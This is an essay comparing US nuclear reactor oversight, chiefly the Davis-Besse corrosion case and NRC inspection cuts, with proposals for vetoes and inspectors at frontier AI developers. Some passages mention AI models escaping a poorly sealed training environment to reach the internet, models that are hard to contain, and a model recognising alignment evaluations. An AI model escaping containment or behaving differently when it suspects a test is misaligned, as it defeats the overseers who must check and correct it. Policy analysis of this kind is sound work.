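Brazil had a golden share in Vale and an agency to inspect the company's dams, but the agency was badly short of inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a much stronger regulator. It must consent in writing before anyone can take over a reactor licence, and it stations at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Even so, its inspectors missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers discovered the damage in March 2002, acid had eaten through 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick.

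### Who may own a reactor

The NRC's veto over ownership comes from a regulation, so it applies to every reactor, whether or not the government ever owned it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of licenses* bars any transfer of a reactor licence "unless the Commission gives its consent in writing". The rule covers direct transfers, such as the sale of a plant, and indirect ones, such as a new holding company taking control of the licence holder. It sets no deadline, so the NRC can hold up a sale by not replying, as the British government can at Rolls-Royce.

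A buyer must provide much the same information about its identity, expertise and finances as an applicant for a new licence. Reviewers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check that the buyer can afford to run the plant and eventually dismantle it. Expertise is seldom an issue in an indirect transfer, because the licence holder stays the same. In a direct transfer, the depth of the review depends on how much the plant's staff and organisation will change. Most deals change little at the plant, according to the NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers*.

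The Atomic Energy Act also prohibited foreign ownership, control or domination of a reactor. The NRC treated a company as foreign-controlled if a foreign interest had the power to decide matters affecting its management or operations, whether or not it used that power. For example, a plan for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland ran into the ban and collapsed after the American partner withdrew, leaving the French company EDF as the only applicant (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment*, 2026).

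Congress relaxed the ban in 2024, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) put the change into effect on 7 July 2026. Companies from 37 countries, including India and nearly all the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can now own a majority of an American reactor. The NRC must still find that licensing a particular company would not harm national security or public safety. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* supports the change but points out that the NRC has never published a method for judging this.

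### How the NRC supervises a running plant

A reactor licence includes technical specifications, which set limits on things such as leakage and require regular tests. An operator must apply for a licence amendment to change one of these limits. For many other changes, the operator first decides for itself whether it needs an amendment.

Arora (2013) argues in *Davis-Besse* that the owner of the San Onofre plant in California misused this freedom when it replaced its steam generators. The company said the new generators were essentially the same as the old ones in form, fit and function. Arora, a former engineer at the plant, thought changes to the tubes and steam flow required a full review. One generator leaked in January 2012, and neither reactor ran again.

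Resident inspectors work at the plant every day, walking through it, watching the control room and reading the operator's reports of problems. Specialists from regional offices visit for more detailed inspections. The NRC grades their findings by risk to safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. The NRC also colour-codes performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which the operators report themselves. A plant with poor results gets more inspections.

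The NRC can order a shutdown if it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe. By 2004 it had done this only once to an operating plant, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office. That was in 1987, after the NRC found control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

Operators pay for most of this supervision. The annual fee for 2026 is about $5.55 million per operating reactor (PolicyRisk, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*), and the NRC's budget is $971.5 million (American Nuclear Society, *NRC news*).

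### Signs of a leak at Davis-Besse

At Davis-Besse, the fuel sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The vessel has a removable lid, called the head, and tubes called nozzles pass through it to hold the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction but can corrode the head if it leaks out. If the head gave way, the water would escape, and the fuel would probably melt if backup systems also failed.

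The NRC and the industry had known about this kind of corrosion for about thirty years, and GAO describes several signs of it at Davis-Besse. Until mid-1998, leaks from unidentified sources there released about 0.06 gallons of water a minute, but the rate then rose as high as 0.8. FirstEnergy, the operator, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the plant still leaked 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, roughly three to four times the rate before mid-1998. The NRC did not press for an explanation because the limit was 1 gallon a minute.

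Boric acid was also collecting elsewhere in the building. FirstEnergy cleaned it off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and rust particles appeared in the filters of radiation monitors. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy did not finish the cleaning but recorded it as complete.

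Unlike the government directors at Vale and Volkswagen, the inspectors had access to daily operations, but they did not know what the signs meant. Specialists at NRC headquarters might have known. Headquarters had written to operators about boric acid corrosion in 1988, yet the regional inspector who oversaw the refuelling in 2000 was unaware of such letters. The NRC's inspector general, in Bell (2004), *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, also blamed poor communication. A resident inspector had reported bad conditions to his manager, but the report did not reach other managers in the region.

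Davis-Besse's good ratings, all of them green, made closer attention less likely. The regional office was busy with plants it considered more troubled, and it left the post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse vacant for more than a year and a half in total. Inspectors had mentioned leaks, acid and rust in their reports before 2000, but the new grading system limited reports to problems of more than minor significance. Since the leakage was below the limit, it no longer appeared in them.

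### The delayed inspection

In early 2001 staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. If such a crack grew far enough, the pressure could blow the nozzle out of the head. In August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspections required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it shut Davis-Besse down to refuel at the end of March 2002.

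By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 reactors whose operator had neither agreed to the deadline nor obtained an extension. Cracks had been found in all six similar reactors from the same manufacturer. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, the agency's lawyers raised no objection, and on 21 November its most senior official sent the draft to the commissioners.

The NRC never issued the order. About a week later, a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. FirstEnergy sent a list by that afternoon, offering to shut down the reactor on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then, and take precautions such as extra training.

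The next day, between 12 and 16 staff discussed the offer and voted twice. The first vote was on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three people wanted the order. The second was only on whether they expected a nozzle blowout or another serious safety event before 16 February. Nobody did, and the NRC accepted the offer.

When FirstEnergy finally inspected the nozzles, it found cracks in five of them, within the range the staff had predicted. During the repairs, workers found the cavity in the vessel head, which nobody had predicted. The NRC later estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, although the estimate was very uncertain. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including replacement electricity.

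### The dispute over the delay

In a December 2002 report on the decision, which Arora reproduces, the inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the delay. He also found that staff had set themselves too high a standard of proof. They could act if they lacked reasonable assurance of safety, but many wanted proof that a nozzle was leaking, which required the inspection that FirstEnergy was trying to postpone.

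Staff had chosen 31 December as the deadline to give operators time to find scarce equipment, so they had no good answer when the commissioners' advisers asked why 5 January would be more dangerous. Staff also kept no record of the votes and took a year to write down their reasons for accepting the delay.

The NRC's chairman replied for all the commissioners in Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading", though he agreed that staff should have documented their reasons sooner. He argued that safety had come first, since the experts had agreed that the plant could run until February, the cracks were no worse than they had predicted, and nobody had known about the corrosion.

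That is a reasonable defence of the staff's judgment about the nozzles, but it is less convincing about the risk of letting the plant run. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's estimate understated the risk, and even that estimate was above the level the NRC normally accepted. The unanimous vote was also on a narrower question than whether to issue the order. Steve Long, one of the three who had wanted the order, later complained in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* that various people had misrepresented his disagreement.

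An inspection in December would not have prevented the corrosion, which had been going on for at least four years, but it would have avoided six or seven weeks of operation with only the thin lining holding back the water. Failing to examine the vessel head properly in 2000 was probably the bigger mistake.

The NRC had the power to stop the reactor. FirstEnergy's president told the inspector general that if the NRC staff had remained unconvinced, the company would have shut it down after a phone call. As at Granite City, officials might have got what they wanted without a formal order, but this time they chose to compromise.

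GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions and a way to detect early signs of declining safety. The NRC rejected both, saying that it already had enough guidance and that getting involved in the aspects of a company's work that might reveal a decline would amount to managing the plant.

### Fewer inspections from 2026

After Davis-Besse, the NRC required more thorough examinations of vessel heads and gave its inspectors more training. In 2026 it decided to reduce routine inspections. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed cutting them by 38 per cent at a typical two-reactor site, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. At the NRC's new rate of $337 an hour, the difference comes to about $260,000 a year per site, which is small compared with the annual fees.

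The argument for the cut is that plants have become safer. The yearly number of events that might have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, and reactors now have about half as many emergency shutdowns. Some inspections also seemed to find little. Over ten years, inspectors made 12 findings more serious than green about how operators identify and fix problems, but none came from the large team inspection the NRC held every two years to check this.

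King also listed drawbacks. Without large teams and detailed reviews, inspectors may miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice early signs of declining safety. Both happened at Davis-Besse. Inspectors will even spend less time reviewing boric acid corrosion. Under a new threshold, they will generally document a problem only if it has had an actual effect, although the operator must still correct lesser ones. A slow leak within the limit could therefore go unmentioned in public reports again. The head of the regional office that oversaw Davis-Besse did not concur with the proposal.

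The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March, with changes set out in Herrera (2026), *Staff Requirements*. They kept the team inspection of how operators fix problems, which King wanted to drop, but made it smaller and moved it to every three years. They also cut engineering inspections, which had averaged 280 hours a year, further than he had proposed. King suggested 175 hours a year, and the commissioners approved 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year.

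Operators will also take over the security drills at their plants by 2028, and the NRC will observe the drills instead of leading them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). NRC staff plan to finish a review of the inspection changes in December 2028.

### How ownership approval and inspection support each other

The NRC's veto over ownership did not help prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy was an American company that the NRC considered a good operator, and it was not trying to sell the plant. The NRC reviews a new owner once, and an owner that passes can still neglect a reactor vessel head years later.

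The NRC's veto over new owners makes its inspectors' work easier. The NRC checks a buyer's finances, so the owner is more likely to be able to afford the repairs that inspectors require. The limits in the licence also still apply after a sale. Inspections help with ownership decisions too, since the NRC can presumably consider how a buyer has run its other reactors. The NRC can also review a corporate reorganisation fairly lightly, because its inspectors will still be at the plant afterwards.

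Inspection may make foreign ownership more acceptable, since foreign-owned plants will also have resident inspectors. Similarly, European governments gave up golden shares more readily where a regulator was in place. But the NRC opened reactors to foreign owners in the same year that it cut inspections, so it will rely more on inspection while doing less of it.

### Why AI developers are harder to inspect

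Resident inspectors are an obvious model for proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies, but reactors suit this kind of supervision unusually well. The United States had 104 licensed reactors at 65 sites in 2004. King notes that 13 have closed since 2000 and only four have started or restarted. An inspector can spend years getting to know one plant. Nobody can copy a reactor or send it abroad overnight, whereas an AI developer may replace its leading model within months and run copies of it in several data centres.

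The NRC also has a fairly good idea of what can go wrong. Its staff reviewed the inspection system for the 2026 changes and concluded that the areas chosen in 1999, such as cooling systems, radiation barriers and emergency planning, were still the right ones. The staff can use decades of operating records to estimate the chance that several systems will fail together. AI evaluators have no comparable record, and they may not know which measurements matter. OpenAI's team missed the significance of its agents' messages before the attack on Hugging Face. The inspectors at Davis-Besse made a similar mistake, even though the industry had understood the danger for decades.

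An AI model may be easier to test than a reactor in one way, because evaluators can test one copy while the company keeps using another, so a routine test need not interrupt its business. At Davis-Besse, nobody could properly examine the nozzles without shutting down the reactor, which gave FirstEnergy a strong financial reason to delay.

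## Training, release and weight transfer: what a veto or a regulator could reach

A veto works only on a decision that somebody must formally make and disclose in advance. At a frontier AI developer, selling a model's weights and launching a new public model are both such decisions. Training involves few of them, and a veto cannot prevent someone from stealing the weights. Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would rely mainly on continuous oversight, though each would also let the government block a dangerous model.

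### Approving a training run

Training involves thousands of technical choices, but engineers start a large run on a particular day, after managers have approved a budget and the company has reserved computing power. A charter could require consent before any run above a certain size.

One possible threshold is in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Nvidia's H100 chip can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so a run of that size would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. A company could hardly hide such a project from its finance staff, its directors or the owner of the data centre.

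The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also counts fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, towards the total number of operations. A developer therefore could not stay below the threshold by splitting training into several runs. But better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, and the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

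The veto holder would also have to decide at the start of a training run, when it knew least. The company could describe the data and what smaller trial runs suggest, but evidence that the finished model has a dangerous skill would emerge after the holder had consented.

A charter could require consent in stages, for example before each further quarter of the training run, with test results at each stage. Unless the developer had other work for the chips, they would sit idle while someone interpreted the results. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a 21-day pause for 29,000 chips would cost about $29 million.

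Even then, the veto would not cover ordinary engineering decisions. Engineers choose which answers to reward, which tasks the model practises and how tightly to seal its training environment. Any of these choices can change how a model behaves without changing the size of the training run. An official who approved a run based on its size and budget would probably not have noticed the faulty seal that let OpenAI's models reach the internet in May 2026.

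### Releases, updates and models that stay inside

A public release, with its date and test results, suits a veto better, as the delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee suggest.

Updates are harder to define. A developer can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, by connecting it to new tools or weakening its safeguards. If every change needed consent, the holder would constantly receive trivial requests. The July bill singles out "substantial modifications", which are significant changes in how a developer deploys a model that call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. An official at the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more precise criteria.

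A charter would need a similar definition, and the company would normally be the first to apply it. Similarly, the owner of the San Onofre nuclear plant made the initial decision that its new steam generators did not need a full review.

Internal deployment may come before a release or replace it. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A veto over releases would not cover models kept internal. It might encourage the companies to keep more models internal, since a model that writes code or speeds up research is valuable even without outside customers.

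A charter could say that internal deployment starts when anyone outside the training team uses the model, or when the model first gets passwords that let it act on company systems. Only the company would know when this happened, and its engineers might start using an unfinished version the day it became useful. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Forty versions and a 21-day wait

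Consent requests could accumulate quickly. Suppose a developer produces 40 internal versions and five public releases a year, and the government has 21 days to consider each one. A single team that reviewed them one at a time and used the full 21 days would need 105 days for the public releases. It would need 840 days for the internal versions, or 2.3 years of reviewing for every year of development.

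More teams could clear the backlog, but every version would still have to wait for an answer. The developer would finish a new version about every nine days, so two or three would usually be waiting at once. If engineers needed consent for each version before building the next, they could produce at most 17 a year instead of 40.

With longer reviews of 30 days each, the maximum in President Trump's voluntary scheme, the same team would need 150 days to review the releases and 1,200 to review the internal versions.

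The government could let silence count as consent, as Brazil does at Embraer, but then most versions would probably go through unreviewed. It could also review only versions that reached a set level of capability. If five of the 40 did, the work would again take 105 days. That seems manageable, but the company would run the tests used to select those five, so somebody would have to check the tests too.

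### When weights leave the company

A veto works well for a sale or licence of model weights, because the parties can make the contract conditional on the veto holder's consent. It also works well for publication, provided the company has to ask first.

A veto over weight transfers would have to cover copies as well as sales. Yandex's foundation could veto a technology transfer only if the transfer limited the company's own use of the technology in Russia. Under the wider definition in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to an outsider for use, modification or copying, so a non-exclusive licence would count. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A charter with the same exception would need separate rules for contractors and testers who received a copy.

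Developers also copy weights between data centres as part of running a service. Requiring consent for every copy would be impractical, but a charter could require it before weights went to a new country or hosting company. Staff who manage the computers would know about such a move, and the veto holder could check by asking for an inventory of where the weights are stored.

A model's weights could be stolen before a veto holder or a regulator had time to act. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would be a one-terabyte file, which a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy in about 13 minutes. A veto would not help against such a theft, just as it did not help with the Yandex leak.

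A regulator can make the theft of weights less likely by setting security requirements and checking in advance that developers meet them, but it cannot recall weights once they are stolen. Under the July bill, large developers would have to explain how they protect unpublished weights from unauthorised transfer. They would also have to report unauthorised access to the weights as a "critical safety incident", even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

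### Inflection's staff and technology move to Microsoft

A company can also lose most of what makes it valuable without selling itself. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the AI startup Inflection, and most of its staff. Inflection remained a separate company. Reuters reported that Microsoft would pay it about $650 million. Most of the money was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and about $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

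A golden share that covered only a merger, a change of control or a sale of substantially all assets would probably not have applied to the Inflection deal. Nobody bought Inflection's shares, the company kept the models it licensed out, and the employees themselves chose to leave.

In September 2024 the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff and the related agreements together amounted to a merger it could investigate. It based this on what Microsoft had gained in practice, which is evidence that a regulator can look past the legal form of a deal. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to reduce competition substantially, so the decision does not establish how the CMA would treat a similar deal involving a leading developer.

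A better-drafted veto could have covered part of the transaction. Inflection had to agree to the licence and to give up its legal claims, and a charter could require the government's consent to both decisions. But a government that refused consent could not have made the researchers stay. It might have kept the technology from Microsoft while Inflection lost the people who knew how to develop it.

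Later deals took a similar form. In August 2024 Google licensed technology from the chatbot company Character.AI and rehired its founders, at a cost the *Wall Street Journal* put at $2.7 billion. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its chief executive, in a deal worth $20 billion, according to CNBC. A veto over a frontier developer drafted today would have to cover licences and collective hiring agreements as well as takeovers.

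### China's draft controls on AI exports

A government can require an export licence for weights that cross a border, whoever owns the company. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

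In June the US government had instead treated foreigners' remote access to Anthropic's models as an export. China's approach is easier to apply to a single event, because moving weights to a foreign data centre takes a deliberate decision and leaves records. A company would presumably need a licence even if it owned the foreign data centre. A veto share might not cover that transfer if its terms exempted transfers within a group, as those at Rolls-Royce do. Under China's approach, however, foreign companies could still train their own models on the answers they got through the service.

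The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. This makes sense for old releases, because a licence could not recover files that people have already downloaded. But it may give a developer a reason to publish a model before officials restrict it. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, so officials might still see some of these releases in advance. How much they could stop would depend on how quickly they had to decide and what they checked.

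The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The draft may change. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration lets officials know about a transfer, but like any export rule, it will not help when a company hides the transfer or a thief carries it out.

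### What three American bills would require

The US bills would let officials or outside evaluators monitor a developer's work over time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. None had become law by early December, and none would override stronger state laws.

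The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, a developer spending billions a year would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would assess the developer's safety rules and how the developer applies them, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

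The bill defines catastrophic risk mainly as the risk that a single incident, such as a cyberattack or a model evading control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That leaves much room for judgment, because a developer could defend a substantial risk by forecasting larger benefits.

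A developer would choose its verifier, much as Vale chose the firm that certified its dam. The July bill tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring the verifier to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had verified were not safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. That exception would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

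The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only after a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Anthropic had none of these protections when the government banned Fable 5 in June.

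In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. That matters because employees may notice a problem before an evaluator does. Trahan's later revision dropped the July bill's override of state laws and may have changed other terms.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it would use independent verifiers like those in the FRONTIER Act. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the requirement applies to releases, so a model that never left the company might not need approval.

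The SAFE AI Act draft goes further inside the company. Government evaluators would work at the developer, like resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, the commerce secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. The sponsors also promised civil penalties and incident reporting in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

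The SAFE AI Act draft also covers decisions about training that would be difficult to veto one by one. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grew or on the resources it used to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such limits apply throughout a project, so the developer would not need permission for each experiment, but evaluators would need a reliable way to measure what it had done.

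### EU and California law in force now

The EU's AI Act already imposes continuing duties on developers that put general-purpose models on the European market. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large runs in advance, the Commission may hear about one before it is finished, but the developer does not have to wait for the Commission's consent.

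Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less clear how far the rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

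California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) stresses that it is a law in force, with its own definitions and penalties. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They must normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months.

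SB 53 gives California some information about unreleased models, but the state cannot use the law to block a training run or release in advance. The law's definition of a critical incident also covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A theft could be very serious without causing either, so the broader definition in the FRONTIER Act would be an improvement.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body in the Trump administration, told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

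### Expertise, delay and models that suspect a test

All this oversight depends on people who can understand frontier models. CAISI received a $15 million appropriation, according to a June document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). An earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million a year and allowed higher pay for technical experts. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so the existing budget comes to at most about $3 million for each, which is less than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges to supervise one reactor.

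Khan also points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Without such a measure, the draft SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would be hard to enforce. Officials might find it easier to limit inputs such as computing power, but a developer could still make faster progress with better methods.

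The shortage of staff affects the design of any approval system. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a mandatory evaluation before release, which Khan analysed, CAISI could not have blocked a model, and the developer could have released it if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. In Khan's view, the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up. A rule that stopped every release until CAISI answered would prevent developers from releasing models before they were evaluated, but a slow agency could then delay harmless models for months.

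New laws also take time to work. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not have their full powers until the middle of 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but without evaluators inside the companies, the secretary might have to rely on whatever the developers or their competitors reported, as happened in June.

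Tests may also become less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suspecting a test does not necessarily make a model behave better, but evaluators have to establish whether it does.

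Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, so questioning the engineers may not reveal the problem. The equivalent of measuring cars on the road is examining records of what models do in ordinary work, including inside the company. Evaluators with continuing access could do this, but an official reviewing a request for consent would probably see only the test results.

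### The case for a veto share with information rights

A government could combine a short list of vetoes with access to the developer's work. The developer might need the government's consent to transfer or publish frontier weights, sell the company, or weaken safety and security rules. The government's representatives could question employees, inspect records and bring in outside experts. Yandex's Public Interest Committee had similar investigative powers for the matters on its own list.

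This arrangement has several advantages over a veto alone. If a developer asked to license a model, the government's experts would already know what the model could do and might answer within days. They could also check whether earlier transfers had been made without consent. The developer would have a reason to cooperate with them, since it might soon need approval for another deal.

A veto share might also start working sooner than a new regulator. A developer that agreed to one could write the rights into its charter while Congress was still negotiating.

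Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that a government that supports an AI company with public money or computing power could negotiate access rights and require the company to deposit its safety documents with a third party. Evaluators could then compare those documents with what managers told them later, which would make it harder to change the account of an incident after the fact.

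But Kalash wants any public stake to be passive and held by a fund separate from the regulators, with limited or no votes and no special power over what models produce. A veto share does not fit that advice easily, because its holder would have to judge individual transactions. The government could reduce the danger by keeping the content of models' answers off the list, giving written reasons for every refusal and receiving no dividends.

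The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that regulations covering everyone would address AI risks better than government ownership. This is a strong objection to using veto shares as the main safeguard, because they would bind only the developers that issued them, while a careless competitor could train the same kind of model. The government would also have to hire much the same engineers as a regulator would.

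Information rights alone would not let the government order improvements. If its experts found that a developer's test environment was badly sealed, they could warn the managers and perhaps refuse the next licence deal, but they would need a further power to make the company repair the seal or stop the test. A contract could grant that power, as OpenAI's does for its safety committee, but it would then contain much of what the draft SAFE AI Act would apply to every frontier developer.
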